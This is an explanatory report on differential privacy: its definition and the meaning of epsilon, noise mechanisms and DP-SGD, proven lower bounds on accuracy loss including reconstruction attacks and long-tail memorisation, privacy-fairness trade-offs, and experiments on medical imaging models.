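# Accuracy loss under differential privacy: effects on decisions, misuse of the guarantee, and safeguards

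## Differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. The result may be a single number, such as a count of patients, or an entire machine-learning model. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors proposed the definition in 2006, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it. An organisation normally provides the guarantee by adding random noise during its calculations. The noise that hides individuals also makes the result less accurate.

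The loss of accuracy matters most where people act on the results. Hospitals use trained models to help decide whom to examine, and governments use published counts to decide where money goes. If noise makes the model or the count inaccurate, the people affected by those decisions bear the error, and differential privacy does not guarantee that it is spread evenly among them. A company could also misuse the privacy guarantee. Because the guarantee is mathematically proven, it is persuasive to customers and regulators, and the company could use it to defend collecting more data than people would otherwise accept. Both problems apply to trained models and published statistics.

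Adding noise became attractive because older ways of hiding people in data kept failing. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, recalls Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex together singled out 87% of people in the 1990 US census. Sweeney also mailed the governor of Massachusetts his own health record after he had vouched for a release of "anonymous" records. Publishing only totals doesn't solve the problem either. Dwork and Roth (2014), in the standard textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe a differencing attack, in which someone asks a medical database how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, asks again leaving out Mr X, and subtracts to learn whether he has the trait. If both answers contain noise, the difference no longer reveals this with certainty.

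### The definition

A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the process that turns data into a release, including the added noise. D might be a hospital's records and D′ the same records with one patient removed. Pr is the probability over the random noise, and S is any group of outcomes an attacker might care about, such as "the published count is above 50". The two datasets can swap places in the formula, so neither can make any outcome much more likely than the other does. Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, sets the limit. When δ = 0, the largest ratio the definition allows between the two probabilities is e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is also 0, the output ignores the data completely and is useless.

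Delta (δ) is an allowance for exceeding the ε bound, and it has to be very small. Lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project, show why with a procedure that publishes one row picked at random out of n, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. With a δ of one in a million, a hospital with a million patients could therefore publish one patient's full record each time it ran the procedure. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a practical guide from Google, repeats the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n.

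Epsilon is easier to read as a limit on belief. Imagine an attacker who knows every record except one and wants to know whether a certain person is in the data. Seeing the release can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so at ε = 1 the odds can rise to 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. With δ = 0 the ceilings are:

| ε | e^ε | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 10% | Starting belief 1% |
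|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

The blogger Ted works through the same bound in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* and calls it scary at ε = 5, where a 10% suspicion can become 94% certainty. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, analysts typically pick an ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, while deep learning practitioners have accepted values up to about 10.

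These are worst cases, and a high ε can be less alarming than it looks in the table. Cyffers gives the example of people reporting their favourite emoji out of 3,790 through a scheme that sometimes substitutes a random one. Reporting the true emoji 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3, whereas the same rate on a yes-or-no question requires only 1.1. Still, the proof guarantees only the worst-case limit. A company that advertises ε = 8 has guaranteed very little to a person whom an attacker already half suspects, and any further protection has to be tested by experiment.

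### Noise on a count

The simplest private release is a count with added noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve centred on zero. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, which is the most that one record can change it. Adding or removing one person changes a count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the Laplace mechanism uses a scale of b = 1/ε. The noise has variance 2b², so its standard deviation is √2/ε.

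At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 19 draws in 20 land within 3 of the true count. That standard deviation is 14% of a village's count of 10 cases and 0.014% of a city's count of 10,000. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14, which is 141% of the village's count and 0.14% of the city's. Both counts get the same amount of noise because one person changes either count by one. The noise hardly affects the city's figure, but at ε = 0.1 the village may publish 24 cases, or minus 4, when it has 10.

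Budgets as small as 0.1 are used because privacy losses add up across releases. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls this property, composition, the most important one of differential privacy. If two releases with independent noise each satisfy ε, their probabilities multiply, so the allowed ratio becomes e^ε × e^ε and the pair satisfies 2ε. An agency with a total budget of 1 that wants ten counts on the same people can give each count 0.1. Losses don't add up across separate groups. If each county's count in a table of cases satisfies ε, the whole table does too, however many counties there are, because each person lives in only one.

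A privacy budget goes further when the losses from each query are tracked more precisely than by adding them up, but it remains limited. Dwork and Roth use the term "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery" for the fact that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any method. Theorists have also proved lower bounds on the error of any private method.

Under the post-processing property, no calculation on a differentially private release can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This protects against attackers and also lets an agency adjust its figures, for instance by replacing negative counts with zero. That adjustment introduces bias. Raw Laplace noise is as likely to lower a count as to raise it, but replacing negative counts with zero makes the figures for small places too large on average. At ε = 0.1, a place with a true count of 10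 gets a negative figure about 18% of the time, and replacing those figures with zero raises its average published count from 10 to nearly 12. A place with no cases gets an average published count of 5. These errors no longer cancel when the counts are added together.

### Whose data, and who adds the noise

Differential privacy is defined over datasets that differ in "one record", and whoever deploys it decides what counts as a record. This unit of privacy can be one training example, one person, or one person's data for one day. Ponomareva and colleagues show that the choice greatly affects the strength of the guarantee. If each user contributes up to 20 examples and the developer proves ε = 2 per example, the proof implies only ε = 40 per user, which is too loose to be meaningful. Similarly, if a phone maker promises ε = 1 per day, the daily values add up to ε = 365 over a year.

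Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, define the unit of privacy as a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and count repeated sequences as separate units. Their sampling could draw the same document up to seven times. By the rule for groups of records, a passage that appears in seven sequences has an ε bound of 14 instead of 2. A person whose name recurs across many web pages has an even weaker guarantee.

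Where the noise is added also matters. In the central model, a trusted collector receives people's true data and adds noise once, before publishing. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending the data, so the collector never sees the true data. The oldest local method, randomised response, dates from 1965. Each respondent tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails answers yes or no according to a second toss. People whose true answer is yes say yes 75% of the time, and everyone else says yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

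Removing the need to trust the collector greatly reduces accuracy. In Ted's example, 400 of 1,000 respondents answer yes. Subtracting the 250 yeses expected from the coin flips leaves 150 out of 500 truthful answers, or 30%. That puts the true number of yeses near 300, with a standard deviation of about 27 people. A trusted collector with the real answers and the same ε could publish the count with a standard deviation of 1.3. Ted notes in a companion post, *Local vs. central differential privacy*, that local systems often use a high ε to compensate for the lost accuracy, so the systems that require the least trust may also have the weakest formal guarantee. Distributed methods are a middle option in which cryptography or a shuffling service combines people's contributions before the collector sees them.

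### Training a model with noise

A neural network has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A program takes a random batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that increases the error on those examples fastest. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats.

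One could train a model normally and add noise to the finished weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, explain why that fails. In general nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can shift the final weights, and noise sized for the worst case would wreck the model. They put noise into every step of training instead. One step of their method, DP-SGD, goes like this:

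1. Draw a random sample from the N training examples, each entering with probability L/N, where L is the intended sample size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ × C to every coordinate, and divide by L.
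5. Move the weights a small step against this noisy average.
6. Enter the privacy cost of the step in a running account.

Clipping caps what any one example can contribute, as the sensitivity of 1 does for a count. The finished model is produced by post-processing the noisy gradients, so the guarantee covers it. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee, because any given example is absent from most steps. The calculated ε also depends heavily on the method of proof. For 10,000 steps with 1% samples, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' method gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same model and noise.

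Clipping and noise affect some examples more than others. Clipping shrinks large gradients the most, and these tend to come from unusual examples, while noise obscures patterns that only a few examples support. Google PAIR's 2022 interactive article *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* demonstrates this with handwritten digits. Private models misclassify the few 1s that slant to the left, which are harder to read only because they are rare. More training data reduces the loss of accuracy. With 7,500 training digits, 90% accuracy is possible only with extremely weak privacy, but with 60,000 it is possible at a stricter privacy level than almost any real deployment uses. Anyone who adopts differential privacy therefore has a reason to collect more data, especially about small groups.

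Large models still lose much of their accuracy under differential privacy. Cyffers puts the best non-private accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, at around 90%, against 39.2% for a fully private model at ε = 8. The private model VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3 1B. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. But the noise did reduce memorization. When they prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training passages, it completed none from memory, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some.

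Training a language model with differential privacy can make it state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and scored the share of claims that the real article supported. On science topics, the privately trained VaultGemma reached 39.5% and Gemma 3 reached 50.4%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that predates the articles, reached 39.1%. The scoring was automatic and agreed only loosely with human judges, but in a separate test the judges also found more unsupported claims from a privately fine-tuned model. Ramesh and colleagues propose that noise flattens the model's predictions, which makes wrong continuations more probable, so the model writes something false where it might have written something true.

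They also trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data before the model learned it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. These thresholds come from a toy experiment and should not transfer directly to large training runs, since VaultGemma does answer some trivia at ε = 2. But models trained with differential privacy lose rare facts first, and in medicine a rare fact may be about a rare disease. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that accuracy can hold up on well-structured imaging tasks but often drops severely under strict privacy, with larger losses for some demographic groups. Most of the studies had not checked for group differences.

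### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not limit what a study may conclude about a group. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer learns from a medical database that smoking causes cancer and raises his premium. He is worse off, but the guarantee holds because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his record. The definition is deliberately modest. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should teach nobody anything new about any individual. Dwork later proved this goal impossible for any useful release, as Watson (2026) recounts in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*.

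Differential privacy also does not restrict why an organisation collects data or what it does with the results. Ponomareva and colleagues state that it addresses only anonymisation, and that consent, transparency and keeping data collection to a minimum are separate principles. An advertiser could train a model on records that patients gave to a clinic and still satisfy the definition at ε = 1. Cyffers, who defends differential privacy against its critics, agrees that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, subject, recipient, content and terms, which no single number fully captures.

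People can also claim more than differential privacy guarantees. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in the database will be impossible, when the definition only bounds probabilities. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, is a handbook for checking such claims. Sinha and colleagues warn about a less obvious overclaim, in which a developer trains a model on web data without privacy, fine-tunes it privately on a smaller dataset and calls the whole model private, even though the guarantee covers only the smaller dataset.

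The largest gap in the protection may be the raw data. In the central model the collector keeps every true record, and noise in the published figures does not stop a hacker or a curious employee from reading the originals. NIST observes in a blog post that people often want differential privacy because they distrust the collector, yet the central model, which is more accurate than the local model, requires them to trust it. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting the raw records with ordinary security and access rules that limit them to a small number of trusted administrators and engineers.

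## Mathematical results on how much accuracy must be lost

Better algorithms can recover some of the accuracy lost under differential privacy, but not all of it. Mathematicians have proved lower bounds, which are levels of error that no differentially private method can get below. Each proof depends on assumptions about the data and about what people want to compute, so a bound applies to a hospital or statistics office only if its work fits those assumptions.

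### Answering many questions

In 2003, three years before the definition of differential privacy appeared, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that answering too many questions about a database too accurately reveals its contents. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the simplest form of the attack. A database holds one secret about each of 1,000 people, such as whether they have HIV. The attacker knows everyone's other details, such as age and address, and can ask only how many people with certain details have HIV. Each answer may be wrong by up to 50, or 5% of the population. The attacker asks about every possible group, 2^1,000 in all, and then writes down any list of 1,000 secrets that fits every answer to within 50. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits.

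That list can be wrong about at most 200 people. If it were wrong about more, then more than 100 of the mistakes would go the same way, say people with HIV whom the list marks as not having it. One of the attacker's questions covered exactly those people. Its true answer is above 100, while the answer according to the list is 0. But the published answer is within 50 of both, so they can't be more than 100 apart. The attacker therefore learns the HIV status of at least 800 people, even though every answer may have contained an error.

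An attack that needs 2^1,000 questions is impractical, but Dinur and Nissim's faster attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to the number of people, n, and a computer can run it efficiently. It requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √n. For 10,000 people √n is 100, so an agency that publishes tens of thousands of varied counts about them has to accept errors of somewhere around 1% of the population or risk exposing most of the records. Making a few of the counts very inaccurate does not prevent the attack, which still works when only three-quarters of the answers are accurate.

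The proof doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so the limit applies to any private algorithm, whether or not it is differentially private, as Ullman (2017) points out in *Reconstruction Attacks*. An agency that rounds its figures or swaps records between households faces the same limit. The US Census Bureau later tried a reconstruction attack on its own published tables.

The theorem applies only when many overlapping questions are answered, so it doesn't make every publication dangerous. A clinic that publishes five figures a year is far below the limit. The theorem also doesn't apply to some kinds of question. Cohen and colleagues mention histograms, such as the number of patients in each age band, which a differentially private method can answer with errors far below √n. An error of √n is also not always a serious loss. If the 10,000 people are a random sample, sampling already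 produces errors of about that size. A full census has no sampling error, so the noise is a new source of inaccuracy.

Errors above √n don't guarantee privacy. An agency could answer every question from a random half of its records and scale up the results. No attacker could then recover 75% of the secrets, because half the records were never used, but the answers might reveal everything about the people in the chosen half.

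### The error in a single count

A single count needs much less noise. The Laplace mechanism gives it an error proportional to 1/ε, and no other method can do much better. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and the true count is either 10 or 20. The two datasets differ by ten people, so the probability of any output can differ between them by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7. A method that usually publishes figures near 20 when the count is 20 must therefore also publish them fairly often when the count is 10. For at least one of the two counts, any method with this ε (and δ = 0) is off by 5 or more at least 27% of the time. For other values of ε, the corresponding error is 1/(2ε). This bound doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a better method can't protect small places from errors of this size.

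How much this matters for a decision depends on how uncertain the figure already was. Watson compares the privacy noise in a group's rate with the ordinary sampling error. For a group of m people and a true rate q, the sampling error is about √(q(1 − q)/m) and the noise is about √2/(εm). The noise shrinks faster as the group grows. If a condition affects 10% of the group, the two errors, in percentage points, are:

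| People in the group | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.14 |

In Watson's worked example, the noise is ten times larger for a group of 100 than for one of 10,000, but by these formulas it is a hundred times larger. At ε = 1, a health department that works from survey samples will hardly notice the noise in any of these groups. At ε = 0.1, the noise exceeds the sampling error in every group smaller than about 2,200, and if a department compares rates between small towns, the differences it finds will be mostly noise. These figures are for one count, and splitting the privacy budget among many counts would make each noisier.

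### The error in a trained model

A model contains many numbers to estimate instead of one. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out how the cost grows with that number. They measured how much worse a private model fits its training data than the best possible model of the same type. Averaged over the n people in the data, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the unavoidable gap is

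√p / (εn)

where p is the number of parameters the model has to learn. They scaled the problem so that this average loss can vary by at most 1. The formula applies to (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a small δ. When δ = 0 the gap grows to p/(εn).

The √p arises because DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate of the gradient. The length of the noise vector therefore grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, while clipping limits each person's contribution to a fixed length. Bassily and colleagues showed that a noisy version of gradient descent achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, and that every private algorithm does at least this badly on some datasets.

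For a risk score with 100 parameters at ε = 1, the gap is about 0.001 with 10,000 patients and 0.02 with 500. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.2. Doubling the number of patients halves the gap, and so does cutting the number of parameters to a quarter. A small hospital that wants privacy should therefore prefer a model with few parameters.

Even without privacy, learning from n people leaves an error of roughly 1/√n on new cases. The error added by privacy is smaller than this when n is larger than p/ε², where p is the number of parameters. At ε = 1 that means more people than parameters, and at ε = 0.1 it means more than 100 times as many.

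The proof covers only convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. It also assumes that one person's loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters move, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, but neural networks are not convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The lower bound also describes worst-case datasets that Bassily and colleagues constructed, and models trained on real records may lose less accuracy. A slightly higher loss also may not change a decision. If a patient's predicted risk moves from 80% to 78% and doctors treat everyone above 50%, the patient gets the same treatment.

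### Cases that appear only once

An average over all patients can hide large errors on rare ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, studied long-tailed data, which contain a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. Photographs of birds are an example, since they show many species from many angles. Many kinds appear only once in such data, and a model has to memorise these one-off cases to get them right. In Feldman's definition, a model memorises an example's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it.

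Memorising one-off cases may look wasteful, since some of them are freaks that will never recur. But a single example doesn't reveal how common its kind is. Among 10,000 patients, a disease subtype that affects one person in 10,000 has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and one that affects one in a million has a 1% chance. A hospital that sees one such patient can't tell which kind it has. If it ignores every one-off case, it also ignores the subtypes that will come back. Feldman turned this into a formula:

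error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind of case, given that it appeared once. Feldman calculated τ for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the examples appear only once. A model that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common answers.

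Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a model does, so it directly limits memorisation. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients to choose among ten treatments. One patient has a rare subtype of the disease, and nothing in the other 9,999 records indicates which treatment works for it. A random guess is right 10% of the time. A model that memorises the patient's record chooses the right treatment for the next patient with that subtype, provided the two respond alike. Feldman proved that under differential privacy the chance of a correct choice is at most e^ε × 10% + δ, which is about 27% when ε = 1 and δ is negligible.

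This simple bound reaches 100% at ε = 2.3, so it sets no limit at higher ε. If all ten treatments are equally likely beforehand and δ = 0, a sharper calculation gives a ceiling of e^ε/(e^ε + 9), which is 23% at ε = 1, 45% at ε = 2 and 99.7% at ε = 8. These figures match the earlier ceilings on an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion because the two tasks are the same. Anyone who enters the first patient's description into a model that has memorised the record can read off that patient's treatment. A model that is reliable for the next patient with the subtype therefore can't keep the first patient's treatment secret.

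If the subtype affects one person in 10,000, a million future patients will include about 100 people with it. A model that memorised the first case could treat all 100 correctly, while a private model at ε = 1 would get at most about 23 right on average. The private model's overall accuracy would be less than 0.01 percentage points lower, so a hospital that checks only overall accuracy would not notice. But if 500 such subtypes had each appeared once, they would account for 5% of patients, and the loss would be almost 4 percentage points.

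The ceiling rises quickly when more patients share a subtype. At ε = 1 it is 45% with two patients, 69% with three and 94% with five. A trained model may still do worse than its ceiling. Copying the single patient's record five times would not help, because the guarantee for that person would weaken accordingly, so the hospital has to find new patients. Google PAIR makes the same point about repeating examples from a small class.

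Feldman also showed why the accuracy loss differs between groups. In one calculation, a large group supplies 50,000 examples and a small one 10,000, and each contains 5,000 kinds of case. At a privacy level of ε ≈ 1.8, the extra error is at least 1.5 percentage points in the large group and 3.5 in the small one. Giving the small group a larger ε could reduce its error but would weaken its members' privacy.

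Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later supported this mechanism with experiments in which image classifiers became significantly less accurate when trained without the examples they would have memorised. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, a 2025 paper that builds on Feldman's theory, argues that memorised rare features also help models handle new combinations of those features. If so, forgetting them would reduce accuracy further.

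The weak point is the assumption that nothing else in the data helps with the rare case. A real subtype usually resembles some more common disease, and a model that learned the common disease may guess well. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. It also notes that when many labels are wrong, memorising them can reduce accuracy. If a clerk had entered the wrong treatment for the single patient, a private model would do better by ignoring it.

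### Equal error rates

Other research examines whether a model can be both private and equally accurate for different groups. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) required a classifier to have exactly the same false positive rate, or the same false negative rate, in two groups. They reported that in some cases no differentially private algorithm can meet this requirement and still be useful, even if it knows the whole population.

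Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in an earlier proof and then proved a stronger result. If a private algorithm with δ = 0 guarantees fair classifiers, it can output only classifiers that give everyone the same answer, such as approving every loan. With δ = 0, any classifier the algorithm might output on one dataset must have some chance of being output on every other dataset, because changing one record at a time can shrink that probability but never bring it to zero. Each classifier it could output must therefore be fair for every possible population. But a classifier that treats people differently must reject someone in one group and accept someone in the other, and it is grossly unfair for a population in which most people like the first deserve acceptance and most people like the second deserve rejection.

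The impossibility theorem applies only to algorithms that are certain to produce a fair classifier. Cummings and colleagues also built an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability, and the theorem does not rule it out because it has a small chance of producing an unfair classifier. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) also designed algorithms that combine privacy with approximately equal error rates, although they found new trade-offs with accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, object that the impossibility proof needs δ = 0, which practitioners rarely use.

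Requiring fairness can cause the problem even without privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be read as a lending decision with two equally large groups of applicants. In group A, three-quarters of applicants have a 45% chance of repaying and the rest have a 75% chance. In group B, half have a 75% chance and half an 80% chance. The most accurate lender refuses only applicants with a 45% chance and is right 68.75% of the time, whereas a lender who approves everyone is right 65% of the time. But the first lender turns away many people in group A who would have repaid, and nobody in group B. No rule that approves applicants who would repay equally often in both groups is right more than 65% of the time.

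Sanyal and colleagues proved a result that fits practice better, because it allows a small δ and builds on Feldman's work on long-tailed data. They considered algorithms with ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on any kind of case that appears more than once. For some long-tailed populations, such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5%, but its error on the rare kinds is at least 50 percentage points higher. A buyer who saw only the overall error would miss this gap. They proved only that such populations exist. They also showed that strict privacy and equal accuracy are compatible if the developer accepts a less accurate model for everyone.

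### Who should choose ε

These bounds describe what is possible at a given ε, but they don't determine which ε to use. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) treats that choice as an economic problem. An agency can use its data to produce accurate statistics or to protect privacy, and more of one means less of the other. Both are public goods, since everyone can use a published unemployment rate without using it up, and the same ε protects everyone in the data. Individuals can't each choose their preferred amount, especially in a census that legally requires them to take part, so society has to make one choice for everyone.

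Abowd and Schmutte's rule is to raise ε until the benefit of a little more accuracy equals the harm of a little more privacy loss. For a single count, increasing ε reduces the noise most when ε is small. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the standard deviation of the noise, from 14 people to 7, while raising ε from 1 to 1.1 reduces the standard deviation only from 1.41 to 1.29. The best ε depends on how much people value accuracy and privacy, and Abowd and Schmutte admit that economists know little about this. They also warn that ε limits the worst-case privacy loss, so it may be a poor measure of how much privacy a typical person loses.

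Another objection is that their method adds up everyone's gains and losses, so small benefits to millions of users could outweigh serious harm to a few people. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the army small-area data, which the army used to intern Japanese Americans. Too much noise can also do concentrated harm, because it distorts the figures for small places the most. An agency that cares how harm is distributed would have to give extra weight to the people at risk from too little noise or too much, and it can't derive those weights from the mathematics.

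### Real data and public pretraining

Nobody can calculate from these theorems how much accuracy a particular hospital will lose. The formulas leave out constant factors, and a tenfold error in an estimated gap of 0.02 would change whether it is tolerable. The bounds for trained models concern worst-case datasets. Feldman's formula requires the frequency of each kind of case, and a hospital doesn't know how many rare subtypes exist among its future patients. A hospital can find out its loss only by training models with and without differential privacy and comparing their accuracy group by group.

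Public data may also let developers avoid much of the loss. They can train a model on public images or text without privacy, then fine-tune it privately on patient records. The bounds assume that all of the model's information about the answer comes from the private records. If a model trained on public data already picks the right treatment for a rare subtype 80% of the time, it can reach 80% without learning anything from the one patient with that subtype in the hospital's files. Fine-tuning can also involve far fewer parameters, which reduces √p. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes health care models that matched the accuracy of non-private ones after private fine-tuning and showed no larger gaps between demographic groups.

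But public collections may contain no examples of the rare subtype or anything similar. In that case pretraining doesn't help, and the 23% ceiling at ε = 1 still applies.

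## Experiments with medical models

Researchers have measured the accuracy loss in medical models by training the same model with and without differential privacy. The loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything the model had learned. It depends mostly on how much data the developers have, how varied the cases are, and what the model has already learned before private training begins. Most experiments report only accuracy, but researchers studying the blood thinner warfarin also simulated how the errors would affect patients.

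### Accuracy at strict and loose budgets

Many of these experiments report AUROC, a score for how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a disease than to one who doesn't, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Mohammadi and colleagues, in their review of 74 studies published up to March 2025, collected results for budgets near 1 and for budgets between about 5 and 10. Six of the comparisons are:

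| Data | Score | No privacy | Strict budget | Loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 99.7% | 92.0% (ε = 0.5) | 99.3% (ε = 8) |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 89.7% | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) |
| MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90.0% (ε = 10) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) |
| Magnified images of skin | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |
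| Health data in tables | AUROC | 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% (ε = 10) |

At the loose budgets, the models for CT, X-ray and MRI lost at most 2.3 points. At the strict budgets, they lost 6 to 9 points, and the models for skin images and tabular health data lost more than 25. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses in skin images, speech and tissue slides mainly to smaller datasets and more varied inputs. Even a loss of 7.7 points can matter. When the CT model's AUROC falls from 99.7% to 92.0%, it ranks 80 in 1,000 pairs of patients in the wrong order instead of 3.

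The good results at loose privacy budgets come with a weak guarantee. At ε = 8, the guarantee hardly limits what an attacker can conclude about a patient, yet Mohammadi and colleagues call an ε of 5 to 10 strong protection.

Researchers' choices also affect the reported loss. Two groups trained private chest X-ray models at ε = 0.5, and both models reached an AUROC of 84%. One group's non-private model reached 89.7%, while that of Ziller and colleagues reached 96%, so the reported loss was about 6 points in one study and 12 in the other. In a study of lung tissue slides, accuracy was 82% without privacy, 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. The weaker privacy at ε = 10 should not make a model worse, so part of that difference must come from tuning or from chance variation between training runs. Many of the studies also omit δ or other details needed to check the guarantee.

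Only five of the 74 studies compared accuracy between demographic groups. All five looked at age and sex, and one also looked at race. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, a co-author of the review, led three of the five, so the evidence on group differences comes largely from one team.

### Photographs or X-rays as a starting point

Pretraining was the most consistent remedy in the reviewed studies. In one, private models that started from random weights learned no useful features, while pretrained models kept most of their accuracy. Developers can pretrain on ordinary photographs, which are plentiful, or on medical images, which are scarce but closer to the task. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries.

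The researchers trained a network with 49.5 million weights to apply five labels: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and "no finding". They compared five starting points: random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs), weights from DINOv3 (a model that learned from 1.7 billion web images without labels), and two sets of weights they pretrained themselves on 153,255 labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a US hospital. They pretrained one of these two sets normally and the other with differential privacy. They then fine-tuned the network from each starting point on each of the five collections, without privacy and at four privacy budgets. The table shows the average AUROC over the five collections. The researchers calculated the losses before rounding.

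| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9 | 52.1 | 11.8 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 84.6 | 66.8 | 17.8 |
| Web images (DINOv3) | 85.7 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 82.1 | 5.1 |
| Chest X-rays, privately pretrained | 84.4 | 77.2 | 7.3 |

Without privacy, the choice of pretrained model makes little difference, since all of them score within 3 points of each other. At ε ≤ 1, their scores are spread over 15 points. Pretraining on photographs instead of chest X-rays lowers the score by 2.6 points without privacy and by 15.3 points under strict privacy, so a developer who compared starting points only without privacy would underestimate the difference.

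The likely explanation is that a model which already recognises X-rays needs only small changes. The privacy budget limits the number of noisy training steps, and a model that needs larger changes depends more on those steps. Consistent with this, at ε ≤ 1 the private models pretrained on chest X-rays reached their best score after an average of 19 passes through the data, compared with 39 for those pretrained on photographs. Models that started from random weights never did much better than guessing at any budget.

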